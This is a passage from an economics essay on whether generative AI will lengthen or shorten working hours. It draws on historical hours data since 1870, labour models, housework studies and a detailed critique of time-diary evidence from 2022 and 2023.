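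AI could also change how much employers learn about staff from the quality of their work. The partners surveyed for the Boston Fed's *Rat Race* (1997) ranked the quality of an associate's work above everything else. If AI makes everybody's memos look polished, partners will learn less from quality and may give more weight to hours. There is some evidence of a similar problem in hiring. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) cites research in which AI help with cover letters weakened the link between the letter and the applicant's quality. But software that showed partners which associates did the difficult thinking would make long hours less useful as a signal.

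*Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* gives a different reason for the same long weeks. On this account, highly skilled partners are far more productive than merely competent colleagues, and long hours give a firm useful information about who they are. If AI let an associate get through the same number of cases in less time, the firm could learn as much from a shorter week. If AI did the cases itself, the firm would learn little about the associate and would need another test. Neither explanation clearly applies to jobs without a large prize for a few winners.

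### Faster rivals

Competition can push employers to shorten deadlines by more than AI shortens the work. Suppose a translation job takes 40 hours and agencies usually deliver it in five days. AI cuts the work to 38 hours, and one agency starts promising delivery in four days to win customers. Its rivals match the offer, so no agency gains customers, but each translator now has to work 9.5 hours a day instead of 8.

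The translator's days get longer in this example because the deadline shrank by 20% while the work shrank by only 5%. The week gets longer only if the agency fills the fifth day with another job. If the tools had saved 20%, the job would have fit into four ordinary days. Splitting the job with a second translator would also avoid the longer days, unless handing over takes too long. For AI to lengthen days in this way, customers must value speed, rivals must adopt the tools at about the same time, and sales staff must promise more than the tools deliver.

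### Work and spend

Schor explains long hours by both employers' power and consumers' habits. In an interview with Truthout, she says that American firms after the Second World War were unwilling to use productivity growth to shorten hours, so the gains went into wages, profits and more output. *The Insidious Cycle of Work and Spend* (1992) links Americans' rising consumption to their lack of choice over their schedules, disputing the usual view that they freely chose long hours to pay for high consumption. She argues that people who get a raise but can't choose more time off will spend the raise, get used to the higher standard of living, and then need the income to maintain it.

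This reverses the standard theory of labour supply, because for Schor the hours on offer help shape people's tastes for spending and leisure. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in data because people who like to spend would also seek out jobs with long hours. The Christian Science Monitor's *Work and Spend Cycle Makes Company Slaves* quotes the sociologist John Robinson, who called Schor's figures faulty because they came from the Current Population Survey. Later work found that the survey overstates hours only slightly, which weakens his objection but does not show that the work-and-spend cycle exists.

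Survey answers from some workers on a four-day week fit her argument. In a trial that Fortune (2026) describes, 42% of employees said they would need a raise of 26% to 50% to go back to five days, and 13% said no amount would be enough. A fifth day means 25% more work, so the first group wanted more than their existing hourly rate for it. They had grown used to free time much as others grow used to income. But people whose employers volunteered for such a trial may not be typical, and respondents did not have to act on their answers.

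AI would feed the cycle only if employers passed its gains on to workers as raises and refused to offer time off instead. But Schor says that workers no longer get the benefits of productivity growth. If that holds for AI, workers would have no extra income to get used to, and only employers' power over schedules would keep hours long.

### When the target stays the same

Workers keep the time they save if their employer asks only for a fixed amount of output. An analyst who must write ten reports a week and finishes them in 38 hours instead of 40 has two hours to relax at work or, if the manager allows it, at home. Suh and Oh attribute the lack of output gains in their Korean survey to such quotas.

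Holmström describes how quotas encourage people to hold back. A salesperson who has reached this month's target may delay further sales so that they count toward next month's. If each sale earned the same commission, the salesperson would lose this reason to delay sales and stop early. This is one advantage of the constant share b in the 1987 model. The more AI helps people reach their targets early, the more an employer gains by raising the targets or replacing them with a commission.

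Workers can keep the time AI saves them by hiding it, which is easiest when they use AI on their own accounts and the manager sees only the finished report. If a manager raises the quota whenever someone finishes early, people learn to wait until the deadline to hand in their work. An employer may then leave the quota alone, because the loss of trust from raising it would outweigh the extra output. Software that records how long each task takes would make the saved time much harder to keep.

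Some employers openly give saved time back to their staff. In 2018 Andrew Barnes, who ran the New Zealand finance company Perpetual Guardian, offered his staff a four-day, 32-hour week at full pay if they completed as much work as before. Schor reports in ZNetwork that productivity did not fall and that the change cost the company nothing. To do 40 hours' work in 32, staff must produce 25% more per hour, far beyond the 5% that AI users typically save. Many of the firms that later tried the idea found the time mainly by cutting meetings. They also reported fewer resignations and better applicants, which matter most to employers who struggle to hire. If AI made staff easier to replace, employers would have less reason to offer shorter weeks.

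Fahn and colleagues describe a less pleasant way for AI to reduce work. In their model, AI makes adequate work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Suppose good output is worth 100 to a firm. A careful worker always produces it, at a personal cost of 30. A worker who does the minimum produces it 60% of the time, at a cost of 15. The worker's best alternative to the job is worth 5. The firm can't observe how careful the worker is, so it pays only for good output. Care raises the chance of payment by 40 percentage points and costs an extra 15, so the worker will take care only if the payment is at least 15 ÷ 0.4 = 37.5. That leaves the firm a profit of 62.5, against 40 if it accepts minimal effort at an average pay of 20.

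Now AI lowers the cost of minimal effort to 5 and of careful work to 28. The payment needed to get careful work rises to 23 ÷ 0.4 = 57.5, and the profit from careful work falls to 42.5. Minimal effort needs average pay of only 10 and brings a profit of 50, so the firm accepts minimal effort. The worker's pay minus the cost of effort drops from 7.5 to 5, and the firm's profit drops from 62.5 to 50. The firm can't prevent these losses if workers adopt AI on their own.

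This model is about effort, so reading it as a forecast of shorter hours requires the same leap from effort to hours that Jiang and colleagues make in predicting longer ones. The model also reverses their conclusion about bargaining power. If workers' outside option were above 12.5, accepting minimal effort would be less profitable, and the firm would go back to paying for careful work. Better alternatives would then give workers more demanding jobs at higher pay, not more leisure.

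## What happened to working hours after earlier technologies?

In theory, a time saving can lengthen the working week, shorten it or leave it unchanged. Most accounts of what happened in practice start with John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes expected the standard of living in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times as high a hundred years later, and thought that people would share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

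Keynes assumed no important wars and no important growth in population. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which come from wanting to be ahead of the neighbours. He conceded that relative needs might never end, but thought that people would soon satisfy their absolute ones and turn their energy to other things. He wrote in terms of averages and said little about who would receive the extra income, or why an employer would offer a fifteen-hour job.

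The two halves of the forecast are also hard to achieve together. The full-time American week was 47 hours in 1930 (Friedman, 2015, *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*). To become eight times as rich while cutting the week from 47 hours to 15, people must produce 25 times as much per hour, which takes hourly output growth of about 3.3% a year for a century. American labour productivity rose eightfold over the twentieth century, according to Valerie Ramey's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, an overview for the National Bureau of Economic Research. With that much growth, a fifteen-hour week would have left people about two and a half times as rich as when they started.

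Output has grown roughly as Keynes expected, but working hours have fallen much less than he predicted. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts British output per person in 2011 at just over five times its 1931 level. Men's annual hours fell over the same period from 2,500 to 1,840, whereas a fifteen-hour week would mean 780. In the United States, Friedman found output per person on course for an eightfold rise, but the working week shrank only to a little under 39 hours by 1970 and then stayed there, at 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012.

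Weekly hours leave out retirement, where much of the new free time went. At 1931 rates of death and employment, a 20-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement, against 16.4 years at 2011 rates. Crafts found that the total waking hours such a man could expect to spend outside paid work rose by 58%, and estimates that Keynes, using the population forecasts of the 1930s, would have predicted 53%. About three-quarters of the extra retirement came from longer lives, so it was largely a medical gain, and some of the extra time went into housework. But people also have to pay for a long retirement, and Crafts argues that this gave them a reason to keep working full weeks when they were younger. If workers took their gains from AI as earlier retirement, their weekly hours would likewise not change for decades.

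### Longer working years in early industrial England

Keynes could take falling hours for granted because they had been falling for generations, but they seem to have risen in the first decades of industrialisation. Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, estimated them from court records, in which witnesses in London and the north of England often said what they had been doing when they saw a crime. For example, if 45% of witnesses were working during the 16 waking hours, the average working day was 7 hours and 12 minutes. After correcting for crimes being more common at some hours than others, Voth estimated that people worked 2,576 hours a year in 1760, 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830. That is a rise from about 50 hours a week to almost 65.

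The evidence that working hours rose is much stronger than the evidence for how much they rose. Voth's 95% confidence interval for the increase between 1760 and 1830 runs from 138 to 1,422 hours a year. The economic historian Gregory Clark, reviewing Voth's book, objects that it includes only 45 farm workers for about 1750, 54 for 1800 and 37 for 1830, though farming employed a large part of the population. If farm workers worked a steady 3,300 hours a year throughout, national hours rose by only 8%. Some people, such as shopkeepers, were also more likely than others to witness a crime while working, which would inflate the estimates for every year but not necessarily the change between them.

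Machines probably did not directly cause the rise in working hours, because nearly all of it came before 1800, when few people worked in factories. In Voth's sample, annual hours in trade and services rose from 2,510 to 3,340 between 1750 and 1830, while those in manufacturing fell from 3,614 to 3,430, although each figure comes from a few dozen to a few hundred people. People worked more days, but their days did not get longer. The publisher's summary of Voth's book attributes the increase to the disappearance of "St Monday", the custom of taking Monday off, and of many religious and political festivals.

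The historian Jan de Vries argues that households gave up leisure and worked more for the market because they wanted new things to buy, a change he calls the "industrious revolution". In the translator's formula, attractive new goods would make extra spending lose its value more slowly, which means a lower s and a longer week. Poverty would also explain the increase in hours. Voth calculates that consumption per person, adjusted for lost leisure, hardly changed between 1760 and 1830, so ordinary people probably received little for each extra hour. Jevons had noticed that labourers worked longer when food became expensive. Neither explanation requires productivity gains alone to have lengthened the working year, and under either one, employers who wanted their workers to turn up on Mondays could also have played a part.

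### The long fall after 1870

The evidence is much better from the late nineteenth century onward. Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin’*, collected hours for eleven European countries, the United States, Canada and Australia. Full-time production workers there averaged 64 hours a week in 1870, 57 in 1913, 48 in 1929, 45 in 1950 and less than 39 by 1990. Holidays and vacation days together rose from an average of 14 a year to 33 by 2000. The table gives their figures for annual hours in four of the countries.

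| Country | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |

The figures up to 1929 cover full-time production workers and those from 1950 on cover all workers, so the spread of part-time work explains some of the later decline.

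Working hours have fallen worldwide, though by less outside rich countries. The global average fell from about 3,200 hours a year in 1800 to 2,100 today, according to the World Inequality Database (2025). In *Global Labour Hours in Paid & Unpaid Work* (2025), the study behind those figures, output per hour rose over the same period from about €0.70 to €16 in today's prices. Hours therefore fell by roughly 0.13% for each 1% rise in productivity, less than the 0.2% that Boppart and Krusell use for rich countries.

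That ratio describes the two centuries well enough, but hours did not fall smoothly. They dropped by seven hours a week in the 43 years before 1913 and then by nine in the next 16. Productivity growth is unlikely to have sped up that much in fourteen countries at once, half of them recovering from a war. But the politics of working time changed quickly. At its founding conference in 1919 the International Labour Organization urged countries to adopt a standard eight-hour day, and Huberman and Minns credit political and social pressure for the drop. Formal law cannot have been essential everywhere, though, because Britain and the United States never ratified the eight-hour resolution and their weeks also shortened by nine or ten hours. The American steel industry shortened its week in the 1920s only under political pressure, and after immigration had dried up and workers were harder to replace.

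The case that rising wages shortened working hours is stronger for the years before 1913. Huberman and Minns find that hours fell faster in Europe than in North America and Australia partly because European wages grew faster in some periods. They also find that hours fell more where a larger share of men could vote, and that unequal pay went with longer hours. Belgium is their clearest example of the link with voting. *Working Hours of the World Unite?* (Huberman 2004) reports that Belgium had the longest working year in 1870. The introduction of universal male suffrage there in 1893 led to a series of laws that shortened the working week. In the United States, where states made the labour laws and enforced them weakly, one study that Huberman and Minns cite found that rising wages were the "most important force" behind shorter weeks.

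These results come from comparing countries and occupations, and Huberman and Minns cannot use the data to separate what workers wanted from what employers offered. Rising productivity paid for the higher wages, and richer workers may have voted for parties that promised shorter hours. Productivity probably made the shorter week possible in every country, while politics and the labour market strongly influenced when it arrived and how short it became.

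A single figure for working hours can be misleading. The American workweek fell from 48 hours in 1929 to 37 in 1938, the lowest in the whole series. It fell because of the Depression, when the government urged employers to share out the available work. By 1950 it was back above 42 hours.

According to Our World in Data, the typical American schedule by 1940 was eight hours a day, five days a week. Later reductions came mostly as vacations, holidays, sick leave and earlier retirement. That pattern suits employers with expensive equipment and employees who have to travel to work, because both prefer whole days off to shorter workdays. Workers could therefore receive a saving of 24 minutes a day, like the one in the ten-person firm, as about twelve extra days off a year while the standard week stayed at 40 hours.

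### Why Americans work longer than Europeans

In 1973 the average American worker put in 134 more hours a year than the average German worker. By 2000 the gap was 415 hours, more than ten 40-hour weeks. Both countries were rich and had access to the same technology, so productivity alone is a poor explanation for the widening gap.

The economist Edward Prescott blamed taxes. A tax on earnings reduces what another hour of work brings in, which encourages people to work less. Whether it also makes them poorer depends on what the government does with the money. Suppose tax takes 40% of the pay for an extra hour in one country and 60% in another, close to the figures Prescott used for the United States and Germany, and that the translator's formula applies with s = 1 and f = 0.5. If the government returns all the money as cash or services that people receive whether or not they work, only the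 substitution effect remains, and someone who would work 40 hours at the lower tax works 35 at the higher one. If the government spends the money on something that leaves people no better off, the tax has the same effect as a pay cut, and hours do not change.

Under these assumptions, taxes could account for a 13% gap in hours per worker, while the actual gap in 2000 was 22%. Prescott came closer to explaining the whole gap because he assumed that people respond to pay far more strongly than f = 0.5 implies.

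Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote attributed most of the gap to unions and labour regulation instead. As Huberman and Minns summarise their argument, European unions pressed for less working time on behalf of their average member, and a "social multiplier" reinforced the result, because time off is worth more when family and friends have it too. Longer vacations fit this account. In 2000 Germans had 42.5 days off, counting public holidays, and Americans had 20, which explains almost half of the difference in annual hours between the two countries. American unions stopped campaigning for shorter hours after the war, as their members rushed to buy consumer goods, which is close to Schor's story of work and spend.

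Gethin and Saez (2025), in *Global Working Hours*, compared the two explanations using labour force surveys from around the world. Among people of prime working age, higher taxes on labour go with shorter hours, both across countries and within countries over time. Adjusting for government transfers only partly weakens the link, which suggests that Prescott's mechanism is not the whole explanation. The link vanishes once they also adjust for rules on working hours and for how many people work in the formal sector, meaning registered businesses where governments can enforce such rules. This favours Alesina and his co-authors' explanation. But governments that tax heavily also tend to regulate hours heavily, so statistical adjustment can't separate the effects of the two policies.

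Huberman and Minns found that in 1900, when taxes on wages were low everywhere, Americans had 5 days off a year, Germans 18 and the French 23. In 1870, workers in the New World also worked longer hours than their income would predict, even after allowing for other differences between countries. Huberman and Minns attribute part of this to the outlook of immigrants and say they can't explain the rest. Modern taxes and unions may have widened the difference rather than created it.

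Friedman argues that slow growth in typical incomes kept the American working week from shrinking after the early 1970s. The median family's income grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3% a year from then until 2012. In 2013 prices, the average hourly wage of non-supervisory workers rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, but had fallen to $20.13 by 2013. He rejects the idea that the main cause was work becoming more pleasant as Americans moved from farming and labouring to managerial and clerical jobs, because that shift was well under way long before the 1970s.

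The timing supports Friedman's argument, since the two trends changed at about the same time. But two trends can change together by chance, and his argument is harder to apply to people whose pay did rise.

### Highly paid men and poor countries

The economists Peter Kuhn and Fernando Lozano found that the share of American men who regularly worked more than 48 hours a week rose between 1979 and 2006, with the largest increase among highly paid, well-educated men on salaries. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the income effect were the main force, because people with the largest raises would then have cut their hours most. Kuhn and Lozano linked the increase to widening pay gaps among men with similar skills, which raised the reward for extra hours.

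British time diaries show a similar reversal. In 1974, men with little education did about 41.5 hours of paid work a week and highly educated men about 37, according to figures Crafts reports. Forty years later, less educated men averaged about 37 hours and highly educated men almost 39. These averages include men without jobs, so some of the decline may reflect unemployment or early retirement rather than a shorter working week.

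Technology may have lengthened working hours indirectly. Most economists Friedman surveys believe that new production technology raised the value of some skills and lowered that of others, which widened pay gaps. In law firms and similar workplaces where a few winners get a large prize, a bigger prize brings longer hours, for the reasons Landers and her co-authors gave. New technology could therefore have lengthened the week for people competing for promotion without changing anyone else's hours. Neither the American nor the British data test this explanation directly.

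Comparisons between poor and rich countries at a single point in time are less clear. Alexander Bick, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and David Lagakos reported in 2018 that adults work substantially more hours in poor countries than in rich ones, among both men and women and across age groups. Within most countries, workers with higher wages also worked shorter hours, but in the richest countries hours were level or rose with wages. This may reflect an income effect, in which people work less as they earn more, that weakens or is outweighed by another effect as countries become rich.

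Gethin and Saez dispute the main pattern. In *Global Working Hours*, they use surveys from 160 countries with 97% of the world's population and find that hours per adult are only weakly related to income. Teenagers and people over 60 work less in richer countries, which they attribute to schools and public pensions. Among people aged 20 to 59, men's hours per worker fall as countries develop, but more women take paid jobs. Gethin writes in a later summary that these two changes cancelled out exactly in many countries.

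The disagreement affects how far prosperity can explain shorter working hours. If Bick and his co-authors are right, people in richer countries choose to work less or get laws that let them, whereas if Gethin and Saez are right, there is hardly any simple link between income and hours among working-age adults. The newer database covers more of the world, though informal work and farm work are hard to measure in any survey. In *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026), Gethin and Saez attribute shorter hours to policy, including overtime rules, paid leave and retirement systems. Their evidence fits that reading, but it does not rule out Boppart and Krusell's reply that voters choose such policies because they have become richer.

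### Washing machines and housework

Housework is a useful case because no employer sets the hours, so a person who saves an hour on laundry can stop working. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that American housewives mostly kept working instead. As appliances spread, families expected cleaner clothes, more varied meals and tidier homes, and housewives took on tasks that servants, laundries or other family members had done.

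In Britain, household standards rose even without new machines. Horrell and Humphries (2026), in *‘Elbow grease and yellow soap’*, assembled 46 observations of the time working women spent on housework, from diaries, court records, oral histories and social surveys. Housework took around 6 hours a day before 1850 and 12 to 14 hours between 1850 and 1933, although most homes still had the old equipment. School attendance was one reason, because teachers and inspectors could now see whether children were clean. One mother contrasted the starched pinafores and blacked boots of her four schoolgirls with her own childhood, when she had gathered stones for farmers. Employers also added to the work. A miner's wife spent an extra 18 hours a week cleaning miners' clothes and bodies after every shift.

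Half of the observations come from London and only four are clearly rural. Horrell and Humphries adjust for this and for family size, but adjustment cannot make a sample of 46 people representative. Paid work is the largest influence they find, with employed women doing about six fewer hours of housework a day than women without jobs. Yet in Birmingham in the early 1900s, investigators judged 55% of the homes of employed wives to be clean and comfortable, against 64% of the homes of full-time housewives with similarly paid husbands. The extra hours of housework seem to have made a fairly small difference, at least in the investigators' judgment.

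Housework still took long hours in homes with electricity. In 1935 the Electrical Association for Women, a British organisation that promoted electric appliances, gathered figures from its branches to show how much time a fully electrified house would save. By those figures, the housewife in such a house still worked almost 50 hours a week.

Crafts gives weekly hours for people aged 25 to 54 in the United States over four decades in which refrigerators and washing machines became common.

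| | Paid work, 1930 | Housework, 1930 | Total, 1930 | Paid work, 1970 | Housework, 1970 | Total, 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.1 | 45.9 | 56.0 | 15.7 | 39.1 | 54.8 |
| Men | 44.7 | 5.8 | 50.5 | 40.1 | 12.0 | 52.1 |

Women gained about an hour a week in total and men lost one and a half. Most of the change was in who did which work. *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey, 2009) covers the whole century by linking old time diaries to modern surveys. Women's housework fell by only about 6 hours a week from 1900 to 1965 and by another 12 from 1965 to 2005. The larger fall came after most homes had the basic machines, as more women took paid jobs and had less time for housework. Men's housework rose by 13 hours a week over the century, and the average for the whole population rose slightly.

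Appliances may still have made it possible for those women to take jobs, though the diaries can't show how many would have done so while washing by hand. The diaries suggest that a time-saving machine frees little time unless people also change their standard for finished work.

Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst compared American time diaries from 1965 to 2003 and found that men gained about six to nine hours of leisure a week, mainly from less paid work, and women about four to eight, mainly from less housework. Less educated people gained the most, which fits the longer hours of highly paid men. The flat American workweek understates the growth in free time because it leaves out housework and people without jobs.

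### Computers, email and smartphones

Office computers spread through rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s, but the length of the American work week did not change. Between 1980 and 2000, annual hours per worker in Huberman and Minns's data rose from 1,853 to 1,878 in the United States, while they fell from 1,696 to 1,463 in Germany and from 1,696 to 1,443 in France. Part-time work and reunification explain some of the German decline. Still, hours moved in opposite directions in countries that bought similar machines, so the computer itself can't have determined them. Employers, unions and governments decided how to use the productivity gains. In the United States, most workers' hourly pay was barely rising.

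This comparison of whole countries would miss an effect on a minority of workers. If computers lengthened the working week for managers and shortened it for clerks, the average might not change.

Email and smartphones could affect working hours without making anyone more productive, because they made it possible to reach people at home. For *The Autonomy Paradox* (2013), Melissa Mazmanian, Wanda Orlikowski and JoAnne Yates interviewed professionals who used mobile email. The users valued being able to choose when and where to work. But as more of them answered messages in the evening, colleagues came to expect it without managers having to demand longer hours, and not answering became harder. The interviews covered a small, self-driven group, and the researchers did not compare the group's hours with those of similar people without the devices, so the study explains how such a norm can grow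 but not how much time it takes.

Official statistics are poorly suited to measuring short spells of evening work. Eldridge and Pabilonia's study of work taken home dates from before most people owned a smartphone, and few people answering a household survey are likely to add up the time they spent on thirty short replies to work messages. The flat average for American working hours could therefore hide some growth in evening work. That growth would have to be modest, or offset by shorter days at the office, because time diaries would probably pick up a large increase.

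### How good a precedent this is for AI

From 1870 to 1913 and after 1950, the working week shortened by about 0.3% a year, or about seven minutes a year for a 40-hour week. Chatbots have been widely available for about four years. Even if they alone had continued that trend, they would have shortened the week by about half an hour, which surveys could easily miss. If AI users' working week changes by several hours within a year or two, in either direction, rising income is probably not the reason. Deadlines, schedules, staffing and expectations can change much faster than income, as they did between 1913 and 1929.

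The long decline in working hours also occurred mainly among production workers, many of whom had fixed hours, overtime pay and unions that bargained over both. AI is spreading quickly among salaried professionals, who often have none of these. Since the 1970s, highly paid men have tended to work longer while others have worked less. That trend is perhaps a closer precedent for AI's heaviest users than the experience of factory workers in 1900. It would be a poor guide for call-centre staff or clerks, whose employers count their hours and can more easily cut jobs when AI saves time.

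Every country used machines during these two centuries, so nobody can observe how far working hours would have fallen without them. Comparing hours between countries provides far more evidence about the effects of laws, unions and taxes than about the effects of steam engines or computers.

Earlier technologies also could not take over new kinds of work as fast as people moved into them. Keynes used "technological unemployment" to mean unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he expected it to be temporary. For most of the century that followed he was right, as farm workers and labourers, or their children, moved into offices and services. If AI can do much of that office work too, it may mainly affect how many people have jobs rather than how long they work.

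## What is the evidence that AI lengthens the working day?

The most detailed evidence that AI lengthens the working day comes from American time diaries. Jiang and colleagues found that after ChatGPT appeared, people in jobs exposed to generative AI added almost four hours to their working week compared with people in less exposed jobs. That is a large change for one year. Between 1913 and 1929, when the working week in industrial countries shrank unusually fast, it fell by a little over half an hour a year.

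Two other sources suggest that AI lengthens the working day. ActivTrak's records of computer activity show longer days among AI users, and two Berkeley researchers watched staff at a technology company fill the time they saved with more work. Neither source measures how AI changed anyone's weekly hours.

### Diaries from 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Jiang and colleagues argue that hardly anyone foresaw the timing, so employers and workers had no chance to adjust beforehand. They compared diaries from 2022 with those from 2023, 8,148 in all. They left out the technology sector, broadly defined, to study people who use AI rather than people who build it. This probably also removed some of the heaviest early users.

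Here they used a score from the economist Andrea Eisfeldt and her colleagues instead of their own patent-based one. It is roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that ChatGPT, alone or built into other software, could speed up substantially. They ranked occupations by this score from 1 to 100 and compared how hours changed in higher-ranked and lower-ranked ones. They adjusted for age, sex, education, race, marital status and number of children, and for anything that affected a whole industry or state in a given year.

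Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week. People in the full twenty-year sample averaged 35.2 hours of work and 55.3 hours of leisure, so these are changes of about 11% and 7%.

The estimate is a difference between occupations. It would be the same whether accountants worked 3.75 hours more or gardeners worked 3.75 hours less, with the other group's hours unchanged. So it does not by itself show that anyone's week got longer.

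It is also imprecise. Jiang and colleagues multiply the working hours in each person's one-day diary by seven, and in the twenty-year sample at least a quarter of people did no work on the day they described. The comparison of 2022 with 2023 probably averages fewer than 20 diaries per occupation per year. The table gives the main estimates for a move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the relevant score, with 95% intervals calculated from the published coefficients and t-statistics.

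| Comparison | Diaries | Change in weekly hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 with 2023, all occupations | 8,148 | +3.75 | 0.9 to 6.6 |
| 2022 with 2023, occupations averaging 45 hours or more | 925 | −1.8 | −19 to 15 |
| 2004–2023, between occupations | 124,059 | +2.25 | 1.0 to 3.5 |
| 2004–2023, within occupations | 124,059 | +1.15 | 0.3 to 2.0 |
| Employees in remote-capable jobs, by exposure to AI monitoring, after 2020 | 10,238 | +2.2 | 0.2 to 4.2 |
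| Self-employed people in the same kinds of jobs | 644 | +0.5 | −19 to 20 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI pushes people with manageable schedules closer to their limits but does not add to the workload of people who already work long hours. The data can't establish that AI spares overworked people. Only 925 diaries came from occupations that averaged at least 45 hours a week in 2021, and the estimate for them is compatible with either a very large fall or a very large rise in working time. The study also groups people by occupation, so someone who works 60 hours a week in an occupation that averages 40 counts as not overworked.

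### Is an effect of almost four hours plausible?

Workers exposed to AI do not necessarily use it, and few people can have used generative AI heavily in 2023. Even in the summer of 2026, Lazer and colleagues found that only 45% of American workers used AI for their work at least once a month. If 45% of workers at the 75th percentile of exposure had already been using it in 2023, and nobody at the 25th, each user would have had to work more than eight hours longer a week to raise the average by 3.75 hours. If the gap in use was 20 percentage points, each user would have had to work almost 19 hours longer.

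Those figures leave out any effect on colleagues who did not use AI. But the tools were new, and Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which only a third of organisations had adopted generative AI in 2023. The time savings were also small, about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week even in late 2024. For the diary estimate to be right, people would have had to add more than six times as much working time as AI was saving a year later.

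Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence that ChatGPT itself was responsible. The estimated increase was 5.9 hours in the quarter of states where people searched Google for ChatGPT most in its first month, against 3.9 hours elsewhere. It was 8.9 hours in jobs that generative AI mainly complements, against 4.5 hours in other jobs. Both differences are in the direction that fits their account, but both are well within the margin of error.

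The comparison also has only one year of data before the event, so it can't show whether hours in more and less exposed jobs had been moving together. Jiang and colleagues chose the short window to keep longer-term trends out of the result. But in their twenty-year data, the link between AI exposure and long hours is steeper after 2014 than before. If the same jobs rank high on both scores, hours in those jobs may have been rising relative to other jobs well before ChatGPT. A slow trend would explain only a small part of a 3.75-hour change in one year, so anything else that changed suddenly in 2023 matters more.

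Remote work is the obvious alternative explanation. Office jobs tend to be exposed to generative AI, and people can often do them from home. In 2022 and 2023, many employers were still changing how many days they wanted staff in the office. Someone who worked from home in 2022 might have recorded breaks for laundry or a school run, then an unbroken eight hours at the office a year later. The adjustment for industry and year removes changes that affected a whole industry, but not changes that affected a firm's accountants and drivers differently. Jiang and colleagues do not control for remote work in this comparison.

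Changes in employment could also distort the result, because the sample includes unemployed people who named a recent occupation. If more people in less exposed jobs were out of work in 2023, the gap in average hours would widen even if nobody with a job changed their schedule. In the twenty-year data, leaving out the unemployed reduces the within-occupation estimate only from 1.15 to 1.0 hours, which suggests the distortion there is small. The ChatGPT estimate lacks the same check.

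### Twenty years of patents

The longer study covers 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and uses the patent-based score, which relies on a very broad definition of AI. The patents include handwriting annotation from 2000, Microsoft's auto-completion from 2002, Meta's personalised feed from 2010 and Apple's multi-touch gestures from 2013. Much of what the score captures before 2020 is therefore software that most people would not call AI.

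People in occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure worked 2.25 hours more than people at the 25th, after adjustment for personal characteristics, industry and state. Some of that gap must come from differences between jobs that are unrelated to AI. The gap shrank to 1.8 hours when Jiang and colleagues adjusted for each job's exposure to robots, routine work and offshoring, and to 1.15 hours when they added occupation fixed effects, which compare each occupation only with itself in other years.

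The estimate uses occupation fixed effects, so it relies on jobs that moved up or down the exposure ranking over time. Few occupations are likely to have moved 50 places, so 1.15 hours overstates the change in a typical job. Workers in an occupation that climbed ten places would have worked about 14 minutes more a week. The ranking always runs from 1 to 100, so the estimate does not capture the fourfold rise in average AI exposure over the period. The result can show that hours grew in jobs that became more exposed relative to others, but not that AI raised hours across the economy.

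The within-occupation result holds under many changes in method. The estimate is 1.2 hours if work includes commuting and socialising with colleagues, and 1.4 hours without weekend diaries. It rises to 2.45 hours when a conventional comparison of the words in patents and job descriptions replaces the GPT model's ratings. This check is useful because the GPT ratings are hard to inspect, though Jiang and colleagues report the correlation between the two scores as 0.51 in the main text and 0.83 in the appendix.

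The effect is no weaker among people paid by the hour, for whom the estimate is 1.65 hours. This is evidence against the idea that hours lengthen mainly because employers get unpaid extra work from salaried staff.

Almost all the lost leisure came from activities away from screens, which fell by 0.9 hours a week. Time spent watching television, playing games and using computers for fun did not change. About half an hour of the drop came from eating, sleeping and personal care, though this part of the estimate is less certain.

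Within an occupation, exposure to AI lengthened women's hours by about two hours a week more than men's, enough to close almost half of the average gap of four and a half hours between them. The effect also seems to depend on a spouse's hours. People whose spouse was in the top quarter for working hours worked 2.2 hours less when their own job was more exposed, while other married people worked about two hours more. The fall is significant only at the 10% level, and it may reflect the need for one parent to look after children.

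Working weeks could also lengthen because employers cut staff and give their tasks to the people who remain. Jiang and colleagues tested this and found no significant relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its employment. They also found no link with involuntary departures in data from LinkedIn profiles. These tests end in 2023, so they can't rule out that firms have done this since.

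### Do higher pay and closer monitoring explain the longer hours?

Jiang and colleagues attribute the longer hours partly to AI making workers more productive. To test this, they had a GPT model judge whether each patent mainly complements or substitutes for an occupation's tasks. It labelled 77% of the patent-occupation pairs as complements and 19% as substitutes. Some labels are debatable. For example, it labelled a system that recommends products to online shoppers as a complement to shop assistants' work, although online shops compete with the shops that employ them.

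Occupations that AI complements more had longer hours. Workers at the 75th percentile of AI complementarity worked 2.8 hours more than those at the 25th, or 1.3 hours more within occupations. Their hourly pay was about 18% higher when comparing across occupations, but only about 2.3% higher within them.

The 2.3% rise in pay is too small to explain the extra work as workers' own choice. An extra 1.3 hours is 3.7% of the average week, so hours rose by about 1.6% for each 1% rise in pay. The self-employed translator, who sets her own hours, would work less than half an hour longer for a raise of that size, even a temporary one. Employers' demands, or some difference between jobs that the study does not capture, must account for the rest.

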